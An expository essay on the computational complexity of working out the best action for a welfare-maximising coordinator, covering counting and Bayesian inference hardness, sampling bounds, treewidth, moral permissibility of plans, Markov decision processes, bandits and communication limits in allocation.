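Counting solutions is probably much harder than deciding whether one exists. In 1979 Leslie Valiant defined the class #P, which contains the counting version of every problem in NP, and showed that counting the solutions of a formula is #P-complete. Dan Roth proved in 1996 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is also #P-complete. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) cites Toda's theorem that one answer to a #P question is enough to solve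 any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. Like the problems in NP, counting needs only polynomial memory, and nobody has proved that it needs more than polynomial time.

This difficulty can affect even a choice between two actions. Suppose the coordinator could instead evacuate 400 people with certainty. Sending the truck is better only if more than half of all settings make the formula true. Deciding whether they do is complete for the complexity class PP, which, as Kwisthout notes, contains all of NP.

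Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Suppose there are $n$ roads, each open independently with probability one half. Two roads lead to each village, and one road may serve several villages. A pattern of open and closed roads works if every village has at least one open road. The pattern with every road open works, but computing the probability that every village is served requires counting all the working patterns and dividing by $2^n$. Roth (1993) showed in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting is intractable even for severely restricted logical formulas, including formulas without "not", such as the condition that every village has an open road.

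### Adding up over people

The expected *number* of villages served is easy to find. Each village has two roads, and both are closed with probability one quarter, so each is served with probability three quarters. A hundred villages give an expected total of 75, whichever roads they share. This works because expectations add:

$$E\left[\sum_{i} u_i\right] = \sum_{i} E[u_i]$$

The equation holds even if people's outcomes depend on one another. Given each person's own probabilities, a coordinator who maximises the sum can compute an action's expected welfare in one pass through the population, in time linear in the number of people.

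The expected minimum depends on the joint distribution of people's well-being. Suppose a village has well-being 1 if it is served and 0 if not. Three roads, each open independently with probability $1/2$, serve three villages. Each village has a different pair of roads and is served if at least one of them is open. The expected sum is $3 \times 3/4 = 2.25$. The minimum is 1 only if all three villages are served, which requires at least two open roads. This happens in four of the eight equally likely patterns, so the expected minimum is $1/2$. If each village had two roads of its own, the individual probabilities and the expected sum would be the same, but the expected minimum would be $(3/4)^3$, or about 0.42. In a large road network, computing the expected minimum means solving the hard counting problem. The same is true of the expected product here, because the product is also 1 only when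 every village is served.

An egalitarian can avoid this by caring about the worst-off person's *expected* well-being, which is $3/4$ in both cases and depends only on individual probabilities. That is a different moral view, because it treats a fair chance as good enough even if someone is certain to end up with nothing.

The additivity of expectations helps combine people's prospects but doesn't help predict them. In the truck example, all 800 people live or die together, and finding even one person's probability of survival requires counting the formula's solutions.

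### Sampling

The coordinator can often settle for an estimate, which she can get by simulating the network many times and averaging the resulting welfare. In each run, she draws a value for each variable after drawing values for its parents. One run takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs she needs. For independent runs with welfare between 0 and 1, the formula in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* implies that the average of $N$ runs misses the true expectation by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough that

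$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is $\ln(40)/0.0002$, or about 18,450 runs. The number of variables does not appear in the formula, so a network of a million variables needs no more runs than a network of ten, though each run takes longer. The number of runs grows faster with precision than with confidence. Cutting the error to 0.001 takes 1.8 million runs, while raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only 38,000.

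The number of runs needed per action also grows slowly with the number of actions. To estimate the expected welfare of all $10^{30}$ allocations of thirty supplies, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.01, the coordinator would need about 364,000 runs for each allocation. Uncertainty multiplies the work by a manageable factor, but the number of allocations makes the task impossible.

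These figures are consistent with the hardness of counting because counting needs far more precision. To recover the number of solutions over thirty coin flips, the coordinator would need an error below $1/2^{31}$. Hoeffding's bound then gives a sample size of more than $8 \times 10^{18}$ runs, about eight billion times the number of outcomes in a full listing.

An absolute error of 0.01 means that the estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, while a relative error of 1% means that it is within 1% of the true value, however small that is. No fast method can guarantee any fixed relative error unless P equals NP, because its estimate would be zero exactly when the true probability is zero, and so would show whether a formula has a solution. Roth found that approximating the number of solutions is also intractable for most of the restricted kinds of formula.

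Approximating a count to within a relative error is still easier than computing it exactly. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that a randomised method can approximate the count to within a chosen factor in polynomial time if it can use a program that solves satisfiability problems. Such programs are often fast in practice, though slow in the worst case. The paper also shows that several other common relaxations do not provably reduce the computation needed, even with such a program.

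### Evidence

The coordinator usually knows something about the situation before she acts, so she needs probabilities conditioned on that evidence. For these conditional probabilities, even absolute error is hard to control. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that guaranteeing any absolute error below one half is NP-hard, even with a single piece of evidence and at most three parents per variable.

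For example, suppose a truck took either the mountain road or the valley road, with equal probability. On the mountain road, it gets through only if a formula over $n$ coin flips is true. On the valley road, it gets through with probability $1/4^n$. The coordinator hears that the truck got through and wants to send a nurse to meet it on the mountain road. If the nurse does good only by finding the truck there, the expected welfare of sending her is the probability that the truck took that road, given that it got through.

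If the formula has no solution, this probability is zero. If it has at least one, the truck gets through on the mountain road with probability at least $1/2^n$, which is $2^n$ times the probability of the fluke. With twenty coin flips, the odds in favour of the mountain road are at least a million to one. An estimate with an error of 0.4 would still distinguish zero from almost one, and so would solve the satisfiability problem.

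| Accuracy required | Without evidence | Given evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Fixed relative error | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Fixed absolute error | Fast, by sampling | NP-hard |

Sampling becomes impractical when the evidence is improbable. The simplest way to take evidence into account is to discard every run that contradicts it. If the evidence has a probability of one in a million, the coordinator keeps about one run in a million, so it needs more than 18 billion runs to get 18,450 useful ones. Ordinary evidence can be this improbable. Any particular combination of twenty independent reports, each equally likely to be good or bad, has a probability of about one in a million, and each further report reduces the share of runs that match.

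### Rare disasters

Rare outcomes cause the same trouble even without evidence. Suppose that releasing water from a dam is certain to save one life but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a collapse that kills two million people. The collapse risk adds two expected deaths, so the release has an expected net loss of one life. If 18,450 releases are simulated, there is a 98% chance that none causes a collapse, in which case the average result is a gain of one life.

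Hoeffding's bound still holds, but it is too loose to help much. Welfare now ranges over about two million lives, so an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 20,000 lives. After 18,450 runs without a collapse, the coordinator can be 95% confident only that the probability of a collapse is below about 1 in 6,150. At that probability, the expected death toll would be 325.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse, the coordinator needs about three million runs, since the chance of seeing none in $N$ runs, $(1 - 10^{-6})^N$, falls to 0.05 at that point. One collapse is a poor basis for an estimate. To know the probability to within 10% with the same confidence, she needs to see nearly 400 collapses, which takes nearly 400 million runs. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) explains that for a given relative error, the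 number of runs grows in inverse proportion to the probability being estimated. She therefore has to know roughly how likely a collapse is before she can tell how many runs she needs, and deciding whether any finite number is enough is NP-hard.

If the collapse depends on one event whose probability is known, she can avoid the problem by assuming that the event occurs, working out the loss, and multiplying it by one millionth. This is harder when the collapse results from a combination of ordinary events. For example, twenty coin flips all come up tails about once in a million tries. If the collapse depends on a complicated formula over such flips, finding a combination that causes it is another satisfiability problem.

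The hardness of approximation depends on near-certainties in the tables. The abstract of *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) notes that the hardness result covers networks whose conditional probabilities may be arbitrarily close to zero. Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised method for networks without such extremes. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) describes this condition as a limit on the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities in the table for each value of a variable. If a road floods with probability 0.6 in wet weather and 0.2 in dry weather, the ratio for a flood is 3. The table for "and" contains a zero, so its ratio has no limit. Without zeros and near-zeros, a network cannot represent a logical formula, and approximation becomes feasible.

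The method bounds the relative error even for unlikely outcomes, but Kwisthout also lists having few pieces of evidence as a condition. A coordinator with twenty reports may not meet that condition. Exact computation also remains hard when all the probabilities in the tables are close to one half.

Dagum and Chavez developed another method, whose running time depends on the fourth power of the product of similar ratios over all the variables, but not on how rare the outcome is. If thirty variables each have a ratio of 2, the product is about a billion even before it is raised to the fourth power, so the method is fast only when most of the dependencies are very weak.

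### Chains and treewidth

Some networks can be solved exactly with little computation. Suppose a river is high with probability 0.8 if it was high the day before, and with probability 0.1 if it was low. It is low today. The probability that it is high tomorrow is 0.1. For the day after, it is $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.17$, and for the third day $0.17 \times 0.8 + 0.83 \times 0.1 = 0.219$. After thirty days it is about one third.

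There are $2^{30}$ possible thirty-day histories, but the calculation never lists them. Once the coordinator has the probabilities for one day, she can forget how the river got there. This method is called variable elimination, because it sums out one variable at a time:

$$P(x_3) = \sum_{x_2} P(x_3 \mid x_2) \sum_{x_1} P(x_2 \mid x_1)\, P(x_1)$$

According to Stenseke, the computation needed for a chain of $n$ variables with $v$ values each is proportional to $nv^2$, which is 120 for this river. The calculation is exact, so a one-in-a-million event takes no more work than a common one.

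Elimination can also make the village problem easy. Suppose thirty roads lie in a line, with a village served by each neighbouring pair. Every village is served if no two neighbouring roads are both closed. Moving along the line, the coordinator counts the patterns that serve every village so far, with separate totals for those ending in an open road and those ending in a closed one. An open road can follow either kind of pattern, but a closed road can follow only an open one. The totals are therefore 1 and 1 after one road, 2 and 1 after two, and 3 and 2 after three. After thirty roads they add up to 2,178,309 patterns out of about a billion, so the probability that every village is served is about 0.2%.

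Treewidth measures how far a network is from being this simple. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag first link any two parents of the same variable and ignore the direction of the arrows. They then put the variables into overlapping groups, called bags, that form a tree. Any two linked variables must share a bag, and the bags containing any given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. For the river, each bag holds two consecutive days, so the treewidth is 1.

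Elimination builds a table for each bag. With yes/no variables and treewidth $w$, the largest table has about $2^{w+1}$ entries. The running time is therefore exponential in the treewidth but linear in the size of the network.

Suppose a hundred districts form a ten-by-ten grid, and flooding in each depends on the districts to its north and west. There are $2^{100}$ joint outcomes, but the coordinator needs to track only about ten districts at a time as she sweeps across the grid, so her tables have a few thousand entries. A fifty-by-fifty grid has a treewidth of about fifty, and its tables have about $2 \times 10^{15}$ entries. Kwisthout and colleagues report that engineers commonly try to limit treewidth by capping the number of parents per variable. The cap isn't enough by itself, since no district in either grid has more than two parents.

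The welfare function can also increase the treewidth. A single variable for "everyone is served" has every village as a parent, which puts all the villages in one bag. Kwisthout and colleagues had the same problem with a variable that is true only if many conditions all hold. They solved it by combining the conditions step by step along the tree of bags, much as the coordinator carries her totals along the line of roads. The expected minimum is therefore feasible to compute when the treewidth is low and well-being takes only a few values.

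Low treewidth is nearly necessary as well as sufficient. The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that satisfiability takes exponential time even when each clause has three variables. Kwisthout and colleagues prove that if this hypothesis is true, no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time. Particular classes of network may still have other structure that an algorithm can exploit. Memory is probably a constraint too. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) gives evidence, based on a recent conjecture, that deterministic methods need memory that grows exponentially with treewidth.

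The order in which the coordinator eliminates variables matters, and finding the best one is itself NP-hard, according to CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*. A good order may be easier to find. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) cites an algorithm that finds an arrangement of width $4w + 1$ if the treewidth is at most $w$, in time quadratic in the size of the network for any fixed $w$. The guarantee is weak in practice, because for a treewidth of 10 it allows a width of 41 and a table with four trillion entries.

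Stenseke warns that a network simple enough for exact inference can get the causal relationships wrong, and the trolley network has a flaw of this kind. It has no arrow from the runaway trolley to either collision, so once the position of the lever is known, the five people in the model are in the same danger whether or not there is a runaway trolley. Adding the two missing arrows raises the count from 22 numbers to 26 and leaves the treewidth at 3.

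Other corrections take much more computation. If the hundred districts face an epidemic instead of a flood, and travellers can carry the infection between any two of them, an accurate network may have to link every pair, which would give it a treewidth of 99. The coordinator could compute an exact answer quickly by keeping only the links between neighbouring districts, but that answer would apply to an epidemic that spreads only between neighbours.

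## Plans that unfold over many steps

Suppose a village has a worn pump that supplies water worth 4 units of welfare a week. Repairing it takes a week, during which the village gets nothing, and the repaired pump then supplies 10 a week. A coordinator who compares only this week's yields keeps the old pump running, because 4 is more than 0. But over twelve weeks, running the worn pump yields 48, while repairing it first yields 110.

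A consequentialist could rightly reply that the repair has better consequences, since they include eleven weeks of better supply. But those weeks follow only if someone then runs the pump, so the coordinator can't evaluate the first step until she has worked out what to do at the later ones. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

### Checking a plan

For the same reason, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) argue for judging whole plans in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. They work out how hard this is under several ethical principles, using a formalism from automated planning called SAS+. A planning task consists of variables with finitely many values each, an initial state, a list of actions and a goal. A state gives every variable a value. An action has a precondition, which determines when the agent can perform it, and effects, which change some of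 the variables and may depend on the current state.

Lindner and colleagues extend this with events that happen at fixed times whatever the agent does. They also give a utility to every action and every fact, where a fact is a variable having a particular value. The utility of an outcome is the sum of the utilities of the facts that are true at the end.

Their version of the trolley problem has four variables: the position of the tram, the position of the lever, whether the one man is alive, and whether the five men are alive. The lever and the five men both start on the right. The agent's only action is pulling the lever. At time 1 the tram moves onto the track that the lever selects, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. The five men are worth 5 alive and −5 dead, the one man is worth 1 alive and −1 dead, and everything else is worth 0. Pulling the lever at time 0 therefore gives a total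 value of $5 - 1 = 4$, and doing nothing gives $-5 + 1 = -4$.

A plan is permissible under the utilitarian principle if no reachable state has a higher utility than the plan's final state. Before the tram arrives, all six people are alive and the utility is 6, but that state doesn't count because every plan continues until the last scheduled event. Pulling the lever is therefore permissible and doing nothing is not.

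Since only the final state counts, the calculation would leave out the pump's week without water unless the modeller added a variable to record it. Grandi (2022) instead states values and goals in a simple temporal logic, which is suited to conditions such as "the village is never without water".

Lindner and colleagues prove that checking whether a given plan is permissible under the utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete. A program could show that a plan is *not* permissible by guessing a route to a better state one action at a time, remembering only the current state, and comparing utilities at the end. This takes only polynomial memory. Any problem that a program can solve in polynomial memory by guessing can also be solved in polynomial memory without guessing, so the problem belongs to PSPACE.

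The proof of hardness starts from plan existence, the problem of deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal. Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw (2013), in *Limitations of Acyclic Causal Graphs for Planning*, credit the proof that this is PSPACE-complete to Bylander and to Bäckström and Nebel. Take any such task, such as getting a convoy through to a town that has been cut off, and change it as follows:

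1. Add two yes/no variables, $g_1$ and $g_2$, which both start out false.
2. Add an action $a_1$ that is always possible and makes $g_1$ true.
3. Add an action $a_2$ that is possible only when the convoy has reached the town, and makes $g_2$ true.
4. Make $g_1$ and $g_2$ worth 1 each when true and everything else worth 0, and make $g_1$ the new goal.

The plan to check is $a_1$ alone, which achieves the new goal and ends with a utility of 1. A utility of 2 is reachable exactly when the convoy can get through. Hence

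$$\langle a_1 \rangle \text{ is permissible} \iff \text{the original task has no solution.}$$

A fast method for checking one-step plans would therefore solve every planning task. The effect of $a_1$ is known and quick to simulate, so the only difficulty is ruling out a better plan.

A plan can be extremely long even if the task has a short description. Suppose thirty sluice gates stand in a row, all shut. A gate can open only when every gate before it is open, and opening it shuts all the gates before it. Thirty short rules describe the task, but getting all thirty gates open takes $2^{30} - 1$ steps, more than a billion. No plan needs more steps than there are states, because a longer plan must return to a state it has already visited, and the planner can cut out the loop. With $n$ yes/no variables, that limit is $2^n$ steps.

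Planning can remain hard even when the actions are simple. Jonsson and colleagues show that deciding whether a plan exists is still PSPACE-complete when each action changes only one variable, has at most two preconditions, and never depends on variables later in a fixed order. They also describe a class of tasks in which deciding whether any plan exists takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a plan of at most a given length exists is PSPACE-hard. An agent that accepts any working plan can therefore have a much easier problem than one that wants the best plan.

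### Other principles

Lindner and colleagues analyse five other principles in the same formalism. They test each one on the lever case and on the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the tram is to push a man in front of it.

| Principle | What the check compares | Complexity | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Nothing beyond the plan's own actions | Polynomial | Permissible | Impermissible |
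| Do no harm | The plan with some actions left out | co-NP-complete | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| No harm as a means | The plan with some effects left out | co-NP-complete | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Double effect | The plan with some effects left out | co-NP-complete | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Asimovian | All possible plans | PSPACE-complete | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Utilitarian | All reachable outcomes | PSPACE-complete | Permissible | Permissible |

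The deontological principle permits a plan if none of its actions is bad in itself. Checking this takes one pass through the plan.

Do-no-harm requires that no harm present at the end could have been avoided by leaving out parts of the plan. Checking this means considering sets of actions as well as single actions. Suppose the coordinator parks a truck and a digger on a bridge, and an ambulance can't cross. Either vehicle alone would have blocked the bridge, so the harm disappears only if both actions are left out. A plan with thirty actions has about a billion possible sets of actions.

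If the plan is impermissible, though, one such set proves it. Problems in which every "no" answer has a certificate of this kind make up the class co-NP, the counterpart of NP. Lindner and colleagues prove hardness with a plan that contains one action for each variable of a logical formula. Performing an action makes its variable true, and omitting the action keeps the variable false. Later actions evaluate the formula and, if it is true, prevent the harm. The harm is therefore avoidable exactly when some choice of actions makes the formula true.

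The principle of double effect has five conditions. No action may be bad in itself, the goal must include something good and nothing bad, no harm may be a means to the goal, and the total utility at the end must be positive. All of these are quick to check except the condition about means, which requires deleting a harmful effect from some of the actions and testing whether the goal still comes about. Pushing the man fails this test, because without his body on the track the five men die.

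The Asimovian principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, forbids every harm that any possible plan would have avoided. It permits nothing in either trolley case, since some plan would have saved the one man and another would have saved the five. It doesn't let an agent trade one person's harm against another's, but it is as computationally hard to check as utilitarianism because it also covers every plan the agent could have followed. In these results, the difficulty of checking a principle depends more on how many alternatives have to be considered than on whether the principle is about consequences or duties.

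The gap between PSPACE and co-NP also depends on allowing exponentially long plans. If a plan can have no more steps than its task description has symbols, a better plan is a short certificate that the given one is impermissible, so the utilitarian check is also in co-NP. The check is still hard, but in this sense no harder than the do-no-harm check. This comparison seems more relevant for an agent who has twelve weeks rather than a billion steps.

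The deontological result is even more sensitive to its assumptions. The moral value of each action is part of the input, so someone has already decided which acts are wrong. The result also applies to checking a plan, not to finding one. A coordinator who has to reach the cut-off town without doing anything forbidden can delete the forbidden actions from her list, but she still has to find a plan, which is PSPACE-complete. Unlike the utilitarian, she may stop looking, because doing nothing is always permissible under this principle. The utilitarian may do nothing only if nothing better is possible.

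Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, ranked the theories differently, finding that hedonism required the least computation and that consequentialism and deontology fell into equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that Reynolds found both consequentialism and deontology to need exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the results in the 2020 journal version of Lindner and colleagues' work.

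The two analyses do not conflict over consequentialism, since every problem in PSPACE is solvable in exponential time. They disagree about deontology because they formalise different tasks. Reynolds defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each theory and measured the time needed to meet it. Lindner and colleagues take the wrongness of each act as given and check a finished plan for bad acts. A deontologist who must work out whether an act is wrong, perhaps by asking what would happen if everybody did it, has to make a prediction first, and that can take as much computation as any prediction the utilitarian makes.

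### Adding chance

Unlike SAS+, a Markov decision process allows the result of an action to depend on chance. It has $N$ states and $k$ actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that the next state is $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. The agent needs a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, because the right action at a later step depends on what has happened by then. A policy gives an action for every state and every number of steps remaining.

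Let $V_h(s)$ be the highest expected total reward obtainable from state $s$ with $h$ steps left, and let $V_0(s) = 0$. Then

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h-1}(s') \right]$$

Suppose the repaired pump wears out again with probability one half in each week that it runs. With one week left, a good pump is worth 10 and a worn one 4. With two weeks left, running a worn pump yields $4 + 4 = 8$ and repairing it yields $0 + 10 = 10$, so she should repair it. A good pump is then worth $10 + \tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = 17$. With three weeks left, running a worn pump yields $4 + 10 = 14$ and repairing it yields $0 + 17 = 17$, so she should repair it again. The best policy is to repair a worn pump in every week except the last.

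Over twelve weeks there are $2^{24}$ policies, about 17 million, since she has two actions for each of the two states in each week. The method finds the best policy by computing 48 values, one for each week, state and action. In general the work is proportional to the horizon times $kN^2$.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding an optimal policy for a Markov decision process is complete for P, with either a finite or an infinite horizon. The problem is therefore tractable, but running many processors in parallel probably can't speed it up dramatically. When chance plays no part, the same problem can be solved very fast in parallel.

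These results assume that the input lists every state. Forty yes/no features, such as whether each of forty roads is open, make $2^{40}$ states, or about $10^{12}$. The transition table for a single action would have about $10^{24}$ entries. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, replacing the table with a succinct description generally raises the complexity exponentially, for example from polynomial to exponential time. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* adds that for some very succinct descriptions, provably no polynomial-time method can compute the best policy.

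When the horizon is short, a computer can follow one possible future at a time and keep only the running totals along it, instead of storing a value for every state. This needs only polynomial memory, but the computer may still have to go through exponentially many futures.

### Hidden states

So far the coordinator can see whether the pump is worn. Suppose instead that the wear is inside the casing and she gets only a weekly reading, high or low, which is right four times out of five. This makes her problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the best action can depend on every reading so far. By the twelfth decision there are $2^{11}$ possible series of readings, and a full policy for the twelve weeks has 4,095 entries instead of 24. A policy for a year has about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$.

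She can condense the readings into a probability that the pump is worn, and for one pump this works well. With $N$ states she needs a probability for each. Different series of readings can lead to different sets of probabilities, so the number of cases she has to plan for can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon, even though the input lists every state. Hiding the state is therefore enough to make a tractable problem hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best one unless certain complexity classes are equal.

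The coordinator could consider only policies short enough to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* finds that computing the expected reward of one such policy is complete for PP, a class that includes questions such as whether more than half of the true/false assignments to a formula's variables make it true. Finding the best small policy is complete for $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$, which here means guessing a policy and then answering such questions about it. This problem is probably easier than the hardest problems in PSPACE, but it is still far from tractable.

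With no limit on the horizon, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always give the right answer and stop, however much time and memory it has. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), settling a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had raised in 1987. Madani and colleagues based an earlier version of the proof, from 1999, on a result about probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random after each one. If the agent gets no useful observations, a plan is a string of actions. Asking whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold is then like asking whether the machine accepts some string with a probability above that threshold.

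With the sluice gates, a search can ignore plans longer than $2^n$ steps, because any such plan repeats a state. But an agent who can't see the state has only probabilities to go on, and these may never repeat exactly. If a good enough plan exists, trying longer and longer plans will eventually find it. If none exists, the search may go on forever, and there is no general rule for when to give up.

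The result covers both discounted and undiscounted rewards. Discounting means multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1, so rewards in the far future add almost nothing. A coordinator who discounts can therefore ignore the distant future and compute the best value to any accuracy she likes, given enough time. But she can't always decide whether the best value is above an exact threshold. Madani and colleagues show that without discounting, even approximating the best value is undecidable.

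Planning can be undecidable for reasons other than hidden facts about the world. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a series of actions can bring about a given state of knowledge, even if the actions change only what agents know and have very simple preconditions.

### One agent and many projects

Hard planning problems also arise when every state is visible and every part of the problem is small. Suppose the coordinator has one crew and twenty half-dug wells, and each week she sends the crew to one of them. Work on a well may go well or badly, but a well without a crew stays as it is. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. If each well can be in three states, there are $3^{20}$ joint states, about 3.5 billion. Yet when rewards are discounted,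 there is a solution that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994) call "ingeniously simple" in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*. For each state of each well, the coordinator computes a number, called an index, from the data on that well alone, which makes sixty numbers in all. Each week she sends the crew to the well whose current state has the highest index.

If the wells are instead villages with an infectious disease, and the crew is a mobile clinic, each village gets better or worse whether or not the clinic is there. This makes the problem a restless bandit, and following the indices no longer guarantees the best policy. The effect of leaving a village this week depends on when the clinic will return, which depends on the state of all the other villages.

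The later version of the paper, *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control* (1999), shows that restless bandits are PSPACE-complete. It also treats networks of queues, such as those formed by patients of several kinds moving between stations in a hospital. Even with simple arrival and service times, several versions of deciding whom to serve next are complete for exponential time, so they provably cannot be solved in polynomial time.

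### Looking ahead by simulation

An agent needs only one good action now, not a complete policy, because she can work out the next action when she reaches the next state. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) shows how to find such an action in time that doesn't depend on the number of states. The method needs only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state.

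From the current state, the method tries each of the $k$ actions $C$ times in the simulator. It does the same from each of the resulting states, and so on to a depth of $H$ steps. States at the bottom of this tree get the value 0. Working back up, the method values each action at its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of its $C$ sampled successors, and gives each state the value of its best action. The agent then takes the action with the highest value in the current state.

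The number of states drops out for the same reason that the number of variables didn't affect the sample size in the estimates of expected welfare. Even if the $C$ samples miss nearly all the possible next states, their average can still be close to the true expectation. Errors at one level do carry over to the level above, but discounting keeps them in check. If sampling adds an error of at most $\lambda$ at each level, the error $\alpha_n$ after $n$ levels satisfies

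$$\alpha_{n+1} = \gamma(\lambda + \alpha_n)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the sampling errors never add up to more than $10\lambda$, however deep the tree.

The number of simulator calls is proportional to $(kC)^H$, which is exponential in the horizon. With two actions and ten samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes about 3.4 million calls, and ten steps ahead takes about $10^{13}$. The proof requires much larger samples. If rewards are at most 1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the total value is at most 10, and guaranteeing a policy within 0.1 of the best would take more than $10^{1300}$ computational steps by the theorem's formula. The theorem shows that the number of states is not a barrier in principle, but its guarantee is of no direct use at this accuracy.

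How far ahead the agent has to look depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. To leave out no more than 1% of the highest possible total, she has to look 44 steps ahead if $\gamma$ is 0.9, 459 if it is 0.99 and about 4,600 if it is 0.999. Many utilitarians think that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, so they have no reason to discount it merely for coming later. They can still use $\gamma$ for the chance that the project continues for another step, or drop it and fix the number of steps in advance, but to give the far future full weight they have to look many steps ahead.

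Kearns and colleagues also prove that no method relying only on a simulator can avoid the exponential growth. In a simple example, a path forks in two at each of $H$ steps, and only one of the $2^H$ endpoints has a reward. The only way to find the reward is to simulate paths until one reaches it, which takes on the order of $2^H$ calls, or about $10^{12}$ for forty forks. Like the bounds for value oracles, this bound doesn't apply to an agent who can read a description of the paths.

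Some changes to the method reduce the computation it needs. Later rewards count for less, so the agent can take fewer samples deeper in the tree, and one such scheme reduces the running time to its square root. If different routes lead to the same state, she can evaluate it once, which keeps the tree to about $N_0 H$ nodes when only $N_0$ states are reachable. She can also replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree with a rough estimate of each state's value, which allows a shallower tree if the estimate is good. With $\gamma = 0.9, however, an error in that estimate still has 59% of its original effect after five steps of looking ahead.

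## Many agents with private information and choices of their own

So far the coordinator has known what each household values, and the households have taken what she gave them. In practice, people know things about their own lives that she doesn't, and they make their own choices. She therefore has to collect information before she can calculate, and she has to predict choices that depend on what people expect from her and from one another.

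### Asking people what they value

When supplies interact, a household may value every bundle of the $m$ supplies differently, so describing its values can take $2^m - 1$ numbers if the empty bundle is worth zero. The coordinator might hope to need far fewer, and always find the best allocation quickly, by basing each question on the earlier answers. For example, if a household says it has no use for the pump, she can ignore half of its bundles.

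Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, consider just two households, both honest and with unlimited computing power, that may exchange messages of any form in any order. They prove that the households, to be sure of maximising the sum of their values, must in the worst case transmit at least as many numbers as it takes to describe one household's values in full.

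The proof gives the households values that mirror each other. Let $M$ be the full set of supplies. If household 1 has values $v$, household 2 values any bundle $S$ at what household 1 would lose by giving it up:

$$\tilde v(S) = v(M) - v(M \setminus S)$$

Every allocation of the supplies then has the same total, $v(M)$, so every allocation is best. Now take other values $w$, with mirror image $\tilde w$. Suppose households with values $v$ and $\tilde v$ have word for word the same conversation as households with values $w$ and $\tilde w$, and it ends by giving $S$ to household 1 and the rest to household 2. If household 1 has values $v$ and household 2 has values $\tilde w$, the conversation will again be the same, because neither household hears anything that would make it answer differently. The total is now $v(S) + w(M) - w(S)$, so $S$ must maximize $v - w$. Pairing $w$ with $\tilde v$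 shows in the same way that $S$ must also minimize $v - w$. The difference is therefore the same for all bundles. It is zero for the empty bundle, so $v$ and $w$ are identical.

The conversation must therefore differ whenever the values differ, and there are so many possible values that some conversations must be very long. Limiting the value of each bundle to 0 or 1 hardly shortens them. For forty items, Nisan and Segal calculate that the two households may have to send about 16 gigabytes, which would take a typist 164 years to type.

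Accepting a worse allocation doesn't help much either. The coordinator can always secure half the best total by asking each household for one number, its value for the whole set, and giving everything to the household that reports more. But guaranteeing more than half can require the same 16 gigabytes. With $N$ households, this method guarantees $1/N$ of the best total, and when there are many more items than households, guaranteeing more takes communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. For some probability distributions over people's values, the average amount of communication needed is exponential too, though Nisan and Segal don't claim that these distributions are realistic.

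Nisan and Segal think that finding out what bidders want is a tighter limit in practice than winner determination, which means choosing the best combination of bids. When they wrote, programs could determine winners for hundreds of items, but simulations that also had to find out what the bidders wanted could not handle more than about a dozen.

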